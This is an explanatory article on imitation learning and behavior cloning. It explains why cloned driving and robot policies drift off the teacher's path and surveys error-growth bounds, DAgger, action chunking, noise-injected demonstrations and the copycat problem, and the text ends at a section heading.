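# Imitation-Trained AI Agents: Why They Look Competent, How They Fail, and How to Test Them

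## What is imitation training, and what does it leave untaught?

Imitation learning trains an agent, a program that chooses one action after another, to reproduce a teacher's behavior from examples. The teacher can be a person, a hand-written controller or another trained model. Research papers often call the teacher the "expert" and the imitating agent, or student, the "learner". Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a reward function that captures what the designer wants. It usually also needs a lot of trial and error, which can be costly or dangerous on a real machine, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. In end-to-end driving, where one network turns sensor readings into driving commands, imitation was the dominant approach at the time of *A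 Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020).

The driver-assistance company comma.ai started out, around 2016, with a network that predicted the steering angle from a camera image, trained on recordings of people driving. A network of this kind can match the drivers very closely on recordings held back from training. But on a highway, comma.ai's network drove for perhaps ten seconds and then drifted to one side of the lane, as the company's founder, geohot (2023), recalled in *Imitation Learning*. Every prediction was slightly wrong. This did no harm on the recordings, where the next image was the same whatever the network predicted. On the road, a slightly wrong angle moved the car slightly, so the next image came from a little nearer the edge of the lane. Careful drivers are seldom or never in that position, so the recordings held little or nothing about how to steer out of it.

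### Policies, demonstrations and the training objective

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action, usually a neural network in current systems. comma.ai's policy took an image and returned a steering angle. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the teacher's observations and actions, such as one drive to work. A rollout is one run in which the agent acts on its own from start to finish. The horizon is the number of steps in the task, so a ten-minute drive at 20 decisions a second has a horizon of 12,000.

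Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It cuts the demonstrations into separate pairs, each an observation *o* with the action *a* that the teacher took there, and fits the policy to the pairs by ordinary supervised learning. If π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* on observing *o*, and there are M pairs, training looks for the network weights that

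maximize (1/M) Σ log π(aⱼ | oⱼ), with the sum over j = 1, …, M.

Imitation training maximizes the average log-probability of the teacher's action given the observation. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives this objective by asking how probable the teacher's recorded actions would be if the student had been choosing them. If we treat the M observation-action pairs as independent, the answer is a product of M probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which policy maximizes it. A policy scores worst when it confidently disagrees with the teacher. Suppose the driver braked at some image. A policy that gave braking a probability of 0.9 scores log 0.9, about −0.1, for that pair, while a policy that gave it 0.01 scores about −4.6.

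Steering angles vary continuously, so the policy usually outputs the center μ of a bell curve over angles. If the curve's width σ is held constant, the log-probability of the driver's angle a is −(a − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant, so maximizing it is the same as minimizing the squared steering error. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a road-following network that the chipmaker NVIDIA trained with this loss.

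The training objective averages error only over the teacher's observations. These come from the teacher's path, the range of situations that the teacher's own behavior leads to. Two driving policies can score the same on this path and behave completely differently one meter to the side of it, because the objective doesn't measure what they do there. The independence assumption also means the objective ignores the order of events, so two steering errors count no more when one leads to the other than when they are unrelated.

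### Why an acting agent breaks the usual assumption

Supervised learning usually assumes that the data a model receives in use resemble its training data. This assumption is reasonable for many tasks. If a program that sorts photographs mistakes a dog for a cat, the mistake does not change which photograph comes next. If the training photographs were a fair sample, the error rate on a held-out part of them is a good estimate of the error rate in use.

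An agent's outputs affect its later inputs. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the defining feature of machines that act in the physical world, whose actions change both their surroundings and the observations available for the next decision. A cloned policy's held-out error is therefore an average over the situations its teacher reached, while its performance depends on an average over the situations it reaches itself. A difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use is called covariate shift, or often distribution shift in driving papers. The correct action for a given view may stay the same, but the frequency of each view changes, and for an imitator this change comes largely from its own actions. An error makes an unfamiliar view more likely, which in turn makes another error more likely, at a rate that depends on the task and the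 policy.

There are therefore two ways to evaluate such an agent. Open-loop evaluation compares the agent's outputs with recorded teacher actions, without letting the outputs affect what happens next. The low loss on held-out driving was an open-loop result. Closed-loop evaluation lets the agent act, in a simulator or in the real world, and assesses the results, as in the ten seconds on the highway.

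Recorded video can be used for both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Bojarski and colleagues used it to build a closed-loop test. Their simulator showed the network a frame, passed its steering command to a model of the vehicle's motion, and then warped the next recorded frame to approximate the view from the simulated car's new position. When the car strayed more than a meter from the lane center, the simulator put it back and counted an intervention, which was assumed to take six seconds. Ten interventions in 600 seconds thus gave a score of 90% autonomy. The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars, trees and buildings, and the reset at one meter meant that the test could not measure recovery from further out. Within those limits, it measured where the network's own steering took the car, which open-loop error does not.

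### ALVINN and the missing examples of recovery

The problem dates from the method's first use on roads. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The network was tiny by later standards. A version from about 1990 had 960 inputs, one for each point of a 30-by-32 image, five hidden units, and 30 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

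ALVINN first learned to steer from a formula rather than a human driver. In *ALVINN*, a paper for a 1988 conference, Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each paired with the curvature that would bring the vehicle to the road center seven meters ahead. On new simulated scenes, the network came within two output units of the correct answer about 90% of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-meter path through woods at half a meter per second. Because a formula can label any view, the scenes could show the road from a wide variety of positions and angles, including ones that a competent driver would avoid. But they took some six hours of computing to generate and did not always match the real road. A network trained on scenes with gentler curves than the test road made errors on sharp curves.

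Pomerleau therefore moved to a human teacher. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how a person drove the van at about four miles per hour for about five minutes while the network trained on the live camera image, with the person's current steering direction as the correct answer. This was behavior cloning on real data. Unlike the synthetic scenes, it gave the network no examples of returning to the middle of the road, because the person never left it. The network would sooner or later stray and need to recover. The 1988 paper had already warned that examples of accurate driving alone would not be enough. A more skillful driver makes the problem worse, since fewer mistakes mean fewer recoveries to record.

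In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau rejected the idea of having the driver swerve on purpose to teach the network to recover. Someone would have to switch off learning during each swerve away from the center and switch it back on for the return, or the network would learn to leave the road as well as rejoin it. The driver would also have to swerve in many different settings, which takes time and is dangerous in traffic.

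Pomerleau solved this by generating the missing views in software. From each camera image, the program made 14 more, shifted sideways (and, in most versions, rotated) as if the van were elsewhere on the road. To find the correct steering for each new image, the program took the point the driver was steering toward, two or three seconds ahead, and computed the arc that would reach it from the simulated position. If *l* is the distance ahead and *d* is how far the van would miss the point by driving straight, the radius of the arc is r = (l² + d²)/2d. With the point 20 meters ahead and a miss of one meter, the van should turn on a radius of about 200 meters. A short stretch of good driving thus yielded examples of recovery that the driver never demonstrated.

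The manufactured images introduced a false cue of their own. Shifting an image leaves an empty strip at its edge, and the program's first method of filling the strip smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear correlated so closely with the correct steering that the network learned to rely on it, and then drove poorly on real images, which have no smear. A more realistic fill cut the average steering error on 100 recorded road images from 3.5 output units to 2.2. Open-loop evaluation was enough to expose this fault because the recorded images lacked the smear.

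To test the whole training scheme, Pomerleau measured the van's position along 100 meters of bicycle path. A network trained only on the raw camera images soon ran off the right side. A second network, trained with shifted and rotated images added, completed the stretch, averaging 29 centimeters right of center with a standard deviation of 63 centimeters. A third, which also trained on a stored set of 200 earlier examples, averaged 3 centimeters right of center with a standard deviation of 15 centimeters. All three trained on the same number of images, so the improvement came from the situations the images showed, not from how many there were. However, the comparison does not show how much of the first network's failure came from a lack of recovery examples, because the training drive had ended in a long right turn and Pomerleau blamed the failure on overlearning that turn.

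Bojarski and colleagues used the same remedy 25 years later at a larger scale. They collected about 72 hours of driving and wrote that a car trained only on the human driver's data would "slowly drift off the road". They mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the central one, generated further shifts and rotations from those images, and labeled each image with the steering needed to bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns between roads, the network steered about 98% of the time. According to geohot, comma.ai instead trained a separate model to estimate where the lane lines were and used its output to correct the steering angle, which pulled the car back toward the center. Both methods added corrections that the raw demonstrations lacked, and both relied on an engineer knowing what recovery looks like, which is fairly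 easy to specify for driving on a road.

### Text as the situation, the next token as the action

Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The terms of behavior cloning apply unchanged if we treat the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. The model is then the policy, a prompt with a finished answer is a demonstration, an answer the model writes itself is a rollout, and the horizon is the answer's length in tokens.

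Supervised fine-tuning, a standard step in turning a raw language model into an assistant, trains the model on answers written by people or other models. It uses the objective above, maximizing the average log-probability of each token given the text before it. During training, that preceding text always comes from the teacher. In use, it consists of the prompt and whatever the model has already written, including any mistakes, so the model's outputs shape its later inputs, as steering does in a self-driving car.

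Distillation trains one model on another model's outputs. If the outputs are finished texts, the training formula does not change. If the teacher also supplies its whole probability distribution over the next token, training replaces the log-probability of the single recorded action with a weighted sum over all possible actions, Σ p(a | o) log π(a | o), where *p* is the teacher's distribution. Santana gives the same rule for any teacher that provides "soft" action probabilities. The student learns more from each position, for instance that two continuations were almost equally good, but the positions still come from the teacher's texts if the student trains on those. The shared formula is a reason to look for the same weakness in language models, but it does not show how serious the weakness is there, because a wrong word and a car at the edge of a lane differ in how easily the next step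 can correct them.

### Two ways off the teacher's path

An agent's own errors can take it off the path even when the road has not changed, as happened at comma.ai. According to Santana, small errors can come from a network too limited to reproduce the teacher, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, or delays between a command and its effect. A change in the world can also put the agent in a situation that its errors did not cause. A student that copied the teacher perfectly everywhere on the path would never leave the path through its own mistakes, but a change in the world could still make it fail.

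Changes of this kind also affected ALVINN. One network learned to follow a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side and drove it without trouble, but swerved from side to side when the van went back the other way. Pomerleau inspected the network and found that it had only weak detectors for the road itself and steered mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left (*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*). In training, the ditch had correlated with the correct steering but was not the reason for it. Passing cars could also cause erratic driving, because a four-minute training drive included few or none of them, as Pomerleau (1992) reported in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*. For robots in general, Gao and colleagues add changes of task and of body. A robot may recognize a new cup without having learned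 how to grip it, and one arm may be unable to make a motion that another makes easily.

The two ways off the path need different remedies. Shifting the camera image teaches a network to return to the center of the road, but it doesn't add passing cars to the training images. For that, Pomerleau had to model what rare events look like and add them to the images, after which a network trained on two miles of highway drove 21.2 miles. Either way off the path can also lead to the other. For example, an unfamiliar object can cause a bad turn that puts the car in an unfamiliar position.

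Tests also differ in which failures they reveal. A closed-loop run on a familiar, empty road will reveal drift but may reveal nothing about how the agent handles traffic. Open-loop evaluation on recordings of the dirt road in the opposite direction could have exposed the network's dependence on the ditch before the network steered there, but could not have shown whether the van would stay on the road.

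## How fast do small errors grow once the agent acts on its own?

How long an imitator such as comma.ai's steering network stays on course depends on how often it errs and how much each error worsens its later steps. We can separate these factors by considering a task of T steps, each either good or bad. The imitator departs from the teacher's action with probability *e* at each step on the teacher's path.

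### One bad step or 37

Let *e* be 0.01 and T be 100. Suppose first that the student corrects every error immediately, so the next step starts back on the teacher's path. A run then contains Te = 1 bad step on average.

Now suppose that the student never recovers. After its first error, every remaining step is bad. The chance of getting through t steps without an error is 0.99ᵗ, so step t is bad with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over the run gives

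Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) = 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37, with the sum over t = 1, …, 100.

Both students agree with the teacher on 99% of recorded steps. When Te is small, the second sum is close to eT²/2, so the number of bad steps grows with the square of the length of the run. At *e* = 0.001, a student that never recovers has about 5 bad steps out of 100 and about 19 out of 200, while a student that always recovers has 0.1 out of 100 and 0.2 out of 200.

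The general bound follows from a similar argument. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and let *e* be the student's average error rate over the T steps of the teacher's path. The chance that the student has made an error by any given step is at most the sum of the error probabilities, Te. Until the first error, student and teacher are in the same situations and do equally well. The student's expected penalty at each step is therefore at most Te higher than the teacher's, and its expected total over T steps is at most T²e higher. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives this result and credits it to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell.

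With *e* = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 bad steps out of 100, which rules nothing out. It is informative only when Te is well below 1. Mistakes can grow as T², though. Ross and colleagues cite an example of predicting a string of two symbols, where each slip flips all later answers until another slip flips them back. The expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹)/4e + 1/2, or about 29 for the same *e* and T.

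Most tasks lie between the two extremes. Ross and colleagues describe them with a number *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. The student's extra cost is at most *uTe*. If a good driver can return a drifting car to its lane within five steps, *u* is about 5. If a wrong action sends a robot down a staircase, *u* can be as large as *T*.

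The proof replaces the teacher with the student one step at a time. It starts with a run in which the teacher takes every action, then lets the student take the first action, then the first two, and so on. Each replacement adds at most *u* times the probability that the two disagree at that step. After *T* replacements, the student takes every action, and the total added is at most *uTe*.

For this bound to hold, *e* must now be the error rate in the situations the student itself reaches, which held-out recordings do not measure. On a highway *u* is small, but that helps only a student that has learned how to recover from its errors, and comma.ai's network had not.

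### DAgger: labels where the student goes

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm that lowers the error rate in those situations directly. They called it DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task, and behavior cloning on these demonstrations produces a first student.
2. The student performs the task while the program records every situation it reaches.
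3. The teacher states what it would have done in each recorded situation.
4. The program adds these labeled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new student on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the first student drifts to the right edge of the lane, the second student trains on images from the right edge labeled "steer left". In early rounds, the teacher can take the controls at randomly chosen steps, because a poor student may otherwise spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

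The guarantee comes from online learning theory, which studies learners that must keep making choices as the data change. Each round trains the policy that best fits all the data so far. For suitable losses, the average error of these successive policies approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight, so at least one of them must do about that well in the situations it reaches itself. If the hindsight policy's average error is ε, then after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. This assumes unlimited runs per round; with a fixed number, the guarantee needs on the order of u²T² rounds.

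"Suitable" here means strongly convex, or roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex in its weights, so for deep networks the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee its results. The theorem also does not guarantee a small ε. If no available policy can fit the teacher's answers in all the collected situations, more rounds will not help.

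DAgger also needs a teacher who is available throughout training and can give good answers in situations that only a worse agent would get into. A program can do this easily, but a person has to choose a steering angle thousands of times for a car that doesn't respond to it. Ross and colleagues used a human teacher for a racing game, *Super Tux Kart*, and a near-optimal planning program for *Super Mario Bros.*, and DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both. Step 2 also requires letting a half-trained student drive, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a public road.

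### When cloning avoids the quadratic cost

The T² bound was long a standard argument for collecting labels in this way. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behavior cloning can do much better than the bound suggests if it trains with log loss. This is the objective from the previous section: maximize the log-probability of the teacher's actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained student satisfies

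D²(P_student, P_teacher) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- P_student and P_teacher are probability distributions over whole rollouts, from the first step to the last.
- D² is the squared Hellinger distance between them. For each possible rollout, take the square roots of its two probabilities, subtract, and square the result; D² is the sum over all rollouts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they share no rollout.
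- Π is the set of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| is their number. Versions for infinite sets replace log |Π| with another measure of the set's complexity.
- δ is the accepted risk that the demonstrations are unrepresentative and the bound fails.
- n is the number of complete demonstrations.

The horizon T does not appear because training fits the distribution of entire rollouts, and each demonstration is one sample from that distribution, however long it is. The log-probability of a demonstration is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, plus environment terms that do not depend on the policy, so maximizing the sum over actions also maximizes the probability of the whole demonstration.

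To turn this into a bound on performance, Foster and colleagues consider the probability that student and teacher disagree at least once in a rollout. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because up to the first disagreement they have taken the same actions and so faced the same situations. A student that is unlikely to disagree with the teacher at all during the teacher's rollouts is therefore just as unlikely to do so during its own. Suppose the teacher is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same situation, and let R be the most reward a rollout can earn. Then the student earns at most 4R × D² less reward than the teacher.

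Combining the two results gives a shortfall of at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this bound is 14% of R, regardless of how many steps the task has.

With *e* = 0.01 over 100 steps, the student in the worked example still has a 63% chance of at least one error, and without recovery it still averages 37 bad steps. The analysis above changes how small *e* should be after training. A given number of demonstrations limits the chance of any error in the whole run, so the permitted error rate per step shrinks as the task gets longer. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, which matches the best earlier guarantees for DAgger.

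The most important condition for the formula is that Π contains the teacher's policy, which is known as realizability. If even the best policy in Π disagrees with the teacher at a rate *a* on the teacher's path, the corresponding guarantee for cloning that minimizes the number of disagreements includes a term proportional to RTa. More demonstrations do not remove this term, and Foster and colleagues note that it is unavoidable in general. When R equals T, the bound is again quadratic in T. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two common cases in which realizability fails, a robot with poorer senses than its human teacher and a small language model trained to copy a large one.

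The result also assumes that log |Π| does not grow with the horizon T. This is reasonable when the same network chooses the action at every step, as in nearly all current systems. Using a separate policy for each step would make log |Π| proportional to T. If the teacher chooses at random among several actions, the shortfall can shrink as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and a task that gives rewards at every step can again require on the order of T² demonstrations. In the worst case, this requirement remains even if the learner can ask the teacher for labels on demand.

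Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by giving each student the same network architecture as its teacher, so that realizability held. The shortfall did not noticeably grow with task length for a simulated two-legged walker or the Atari game *BeamRider*, but it did grow when the task was to close nested brackets in the right order. Longer bracket strings required a more complex teacher, as measured by the size of its network's weights, so Π had to grow with the horizon.

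Under these conditions, no method that queries the teacher can improve on cloning for every set of policies, but such a method can still do better than cloning on particular tasks. In one constructed two-step task, the teacher's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a mistake there is easy to correct in the second step. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction, which takes only a few episodes.

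Sriraman and colleagues found a larger gap when the teacher is noisy. In their model, the teacher takes a random wrong action with probability η at each step, and the student aims to match what the teacher would achieve without these slips. Once η exceeds roughly 1/T, cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with T. One way to see why is that flawless demonstrations become rare as T grows. With η = 0.01, about 37% of 100-step demonstrations contain no slip, but only about one in 23,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps is flawless. If the same noisy teacher instead labels the situations that the student reaches, the required number of rounds grows only with T². This first analysis assumes that the kind and amount of noise are known.

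### Why continuous actions are harder

A language model can choose exactly the same token as its teacher, but a robot that outputs a joint angle will practically never match its teacher to the last decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how this undermines the earlier guarantees. If the teacher's action varies gradually with one number between 0 and 1, a student can learn the action from n examples to within about 1/n, yet the probability that it disagrees with the teacher by some amount remains 1. Bounds that count disagreements or use the Hellinger distance between whole rollouts are then useless. The important quantities are how far the student's action is from the teacher's and whether that distance grows.

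Small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step, apart from a constant factor at the start. Simchowitz and colleagues assume a very strong form of stability, in which the system is stable both when nobody controls it and when the teacher does. They construct tasks for which a student can reach a small error on the teacher's path, but its cost when acting for T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times that error, up to a ceiling set by the policy's smoothness. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and over 17,000 for 200.

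The result applies to "simple" policies. A simple policy ignores history, its average action changes smoothly with the current state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. Behavior cloning fails, and so does any other method that learns only from the demonstrations and returns a simple policy.

#### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems, each with its own teacher, that produce identical demonstrations. In a one-dimensional version, let *x* be the deviation from the teacher's path and *a* be a correction factor chosen by the student. Each step multiplies *x* by 1.1 + *a* in system A and by −1.1 + *a* in system B. These multipliers always differ by 2.2, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.1 or more. If the student cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, any fixed *a* it chooses lets errors grow by at least 10% per step in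 at least one of them.

This toy system is unstable when left alone, but Simchowitz and colleagues show the same problem in stable systems by giving the state two coordinates. With one setting of their parameter, a deviation in the first coordinate of system A would grow by 20% per step on its own, but its interaction with the second coordinate stops this growth. The teacher's demonstrations show how to act along the second coordinate but never show a deviation in the first. Copying the teacher along the second coordinate cancels the stabilizing interaction, so the student needs a correction *a* for the first. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + *a* in system A and by −0.95 + *a* in system B. Teacher A uses −1.2 and teacher B uses 0.95, each of which removes the deviation completely in its own system. The best single correction for both systems is −0.125, which still lets the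 deviation grow by 7.5% per step.

The initial deviation comes from a separate part of the task, which the student can learn only approximately from n demonstrations. If the student did nothing, both systems would settle, but it would not be imitating the teacher. The instability therefore comes from the feedback loop between the system and an imperfect student.

In a simulation of such a task, the student's error on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training, while its performance in its own rollouts got worse. Random actions eventually did better than ordinary behavior cloning. Choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score would have favored later checkpoints, which performed worse when the student acted on its own.

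#### How to escape the trap

The lower bound depends on the policy being simple. In the one-dimensional system, a policy that alternates between a = −1.1 and a = 1.1 removes the deviation within two steps, because one of the two corrections must be right. A policy with memory can observe what its last action did and work out which system it is in. Choosing the sign by coin flip also works most of the time, because the chance that any deviation remains halves at every step, although in the unlucky cases the deviation grows quickly. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, can produce this kind of state-dependent randomness, which may partly explain their success. They did better than ordinary cloning in the simulation.

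Better data can also help. If the demonstrations smoothly cover a region around the path instead of a thin line through it, and the teacher recovers from disturbances, the error bound for ordinary cloning with a smooth policy grows linearly with T instead of exponentially. A student with an accurate model of how the system responds to actions could also be restricted to policies that keep the system stable.

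The problem is worse if the system is unstable without the teacher, like a pole balanced on end. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on error that grows as 2ᵀ, where T is the horizon. The bound holds for every policy, including random ones and ones with memory, if the training data consist only of the teacher's normal demonstrations. The proof requires the number of state dimensions to grow with the logarithm of T.

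These lower bounds describe worst cases. They show that low error on the teacher's path cannot guarantee good behavior in continuous control, but they do not predict failure in any particular robot. For example, the simulated walker of Foster and colleagues had continuous actions, and its shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

### Action chunks and disturbed demonstrations

Robot engineers had already adopted two practices that change this result. In the first, action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out several of them before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that action chunking removes the exponential growth in systems that are stable when left alone. The student's total deviation is then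 at most a constant times its error on the teacher's path, however long the run.

Chunking interrupts the harmful loop because the student does not react to its own deviation within a chunk, and the system's natural stability shrinks the deviation. Suppose that reacting to a new observation can triple a deviation, which then shrinks by 10% per step. Eleven steps are enough to undo the tripling, since 3 × 0.9¹¹ is about 0.94. This example simplifies the proof, but it shows why the necessary chunk length depends only on the logarithm of the system's constants. The theorem also assumes that the planned actions would be stable in some model of the system, which need not be accurate.

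To benefit from chunking, the robot has to execute the chunk of actions as well as predict it. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to predict action sequences of various lengths and then varied how many of those actions the robot executed. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, while predicting more actions made little difference. The policy commanded gripper positions, and a fast low-level controller moved the arm to them, so the system the policy controlled was stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

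For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations. While the teacher performs the task, a program adds random noise to the actions before the machine carries them out, but it records the actions the teacher intended. The data then include the teacher's responses to being pushed off the path. The recorded actions don't contain the noise, so the student cannot learn to reproduce it, as it could with the deliberate swerving that Pomerleau rejected. Recording the noisy actions instead had catastrophic results in HalfCheetah.

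If half the demonstrations are disturbed in this way and half are normal, the student's deviation is at most proportional to T times its average error on the mixture. This holds even in unstable systems, if the teacher recovers from disturbances and the system and policies are smooth. The 2ᵀ lower bound does not apply because it covers only undisturbed demonstrations. Random noise works because it enters through the actions, as the student's own errors do. The system amplifies both in the same directions, so the data best cover the directions in which errors would grow fastest. The normal half is needed because noise also shifts the teacher's average path, so a student trained only on disturbed runs would see too little of the original path.

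In HalfCheetah, one round of demonstrations with added noise did about as well as DAgger, without requiring the teacher to label the student's rollouts. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise because the early students' rollouts were so poor. But Zhang and colleagues caution that noise may not suit highly dexterous robots. Adding noise to a car's steering in traffic is also as dangerous as swerving on purpose.

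Two later papers dispute how much of chunking's success in practice comes from stopping the growth of errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses one action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the delayed policy matched or exceeded chunking. A person's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps before it, which suggests that part of chunking's benefit comes from modeling human delay. In other settings, delay did not explain the whole benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an effect like averaging several models, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations taken at many different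 steps.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tests whether chunking helps because it limits error growth. If so, more training data should make long chunks less useful, since it should also reduce error growth. With only 100 demonstrations, error growth did matter, and a student whose teacher used only the current observation performed best when it executed four actions at a time. With more data, the effect was modest, and whether the teacher's actions depended on the past mattered more. These findings are compatible with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which gives conditions under which chunking prevents exponential error growth but does not rule out other benefits. Because chunking may help for other reasons, its success on a robot does not prove that errors would otherwise have grown exponentially.

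### Which result applies to which agent

All these theorems assume that the student performs the same task in the same world as the teacher. When that holds, which theorem applies depends on the actions, the teacher and the system's stability.

| Agent | Relevant result | Growth with the horizon T |
|---|---|---|
| Language model or game player that can represent a deterministic teacher and uses one network throughout | Log-loss bound of Foster and colleagues | None, apart from any growth in the total reward |
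| The same kind of agent, but unable to represent the teacher | Classic bound given by Ross and colleagues | Up to T²e |
| The same kind of agent, copying a teacher that makes random slips | Noisy-teacher bounds of Sriraman and colleagues | Demonstrations needed: exponential; rounds of labels on the student's own situations: T² |
| Any student whose teacher labels the situations it reaches | DAgger | uTε, if the loss is strongly convex |
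| Robot arm with position commands and a simple policy that outputs one action at a time | Lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues | Exponential in the worst case |
| The same arm, executing long enough chunks | Chunking theorem of Zhang and colleagues | None |
| Balancing or running robot trained on normal demonstrations | Lower bound for unstable systems | Exponential in the worst case, for every policy |
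| The same robot, with half the demonstrations disturbed | Noise theorem of Zhang and colleagues | Linear |

A self-driving car is more like the balancing robot than the arm. If the steering stays slightly wrong, the car does not return to its lane by itself, so the chunking theorem does not apply. The training data needs examples of recovery, such as those from Pomerleau's shifted images and NVIDIA's side cameras.

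## Why do imitators copy the teacher's last action or another wrong cue?

A student can match nearly every recorded action and still make its few errors at the moments that decide the outcome. This happens when the observations contain a cue, often the teacher's previous action, that predicts the teacher's next action well in the recordings but does not cause it.

### Right 99 times out of 100

Suppose a recording of a driver waiting at a traffic light contains 100 choices between braking and pressing the throttle. The driver brakes while the light is red and presses the throttle once it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action gets 99 of the 100 choices right and misses only the switch. But if that policy drives the car, the car never leaves the light. In the recording, the previous action changes to "throttle" because the driver switches. When the policy drives, the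 previous action is its own, so it keeps braking.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, use this example to introduce the copycat problem, in which a student learns to repeat the previous action and ignores its cause. They propose that it arises when two conditions hold:

1. The teacher's actions are strongly correlated over time.
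2. The student can easily recover the teacher's past actions from its observations.

Actions in driving and walking usually change smoothly, so each action is strongly correlated with the one before it. A policy that receives two successive camera frames can recover the previous action from them, because a car that hasn't moved between frames was probably braking. The earlier frame is still useful, because a single image does not show how fast other cars are moving.

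The training objective can favor copying the last action over responding to the light. If the copying policy gives a probability of 0.99 to repeating the last action, its average log-probability is 0.99 × log 0.99 + 0.01 × log 0.01, or about −0.06. A policy that ignores the past, reads the light correctly in 95% of frames and gives its answer a probability of 0.95 scores lower, at about −0.20, although it is the only one of the two that responds to the light. If the copying policy samples its actions from its probabilities, the car starts after about 100 steps on average, whether the light is red or green.

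The copying policy errs on only 1% of steps, but it disagrees with the teacher at least once in every recording. The log-loss guarantee of Foster and colleagues depends on the chance that the policy disagrees with the teacher anywhere in a run, so it gives no protection here.

This failure differs from overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training data and does badly on new recordings. Wen and colleagues cite several earlier papers in which policies drove or moved best with a single frame. Adding earlier frames improved the policies' predictions on held-out demonstrations but made their behavior worse.

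### Predicting each action from the last nine

Wen and colleagues tested for copying with six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The students received the joint positions from the two latest frames but no velocities, while the teachers received the full state. The researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the teacher's rollouts and once on the student's. If a student mostly repeats itself, its actions should be easier to predict than its teacher's.

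The student's actions were easier to predict on all six tasks. The table gives the mean squared prediction errors for five of them, along with the average reward per run.

| Task | Error on teacher's actions | Error on student's actions | Ratio | Reward, student / teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 | 38.5 | 565 / 4,963 |
| Hopper | 0.0086 | 0.0011 | 8.0 | 293 / 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 592 / 2,428 |
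| Reacher | 0.0000146 | 0.0000032 | 4.6 | −64 / −10 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 | 820 / 1,336 |

The more predictable a student was compared with its teacher, the smaller the share of the teacher's reward it tended to earn. The Humanoid student earned about 11% and the HalfCheetah student about 61%. One Walker2d student kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah students never started running from a standstill.

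Six tasks is a small sample for a correlation, and the measure cannot show why a robot repeats its actions. A robot that stands still because it misreads its surroundings is also easy to predict. A stronger test would change only the suspected cue.

### The brake light and other wrong cues

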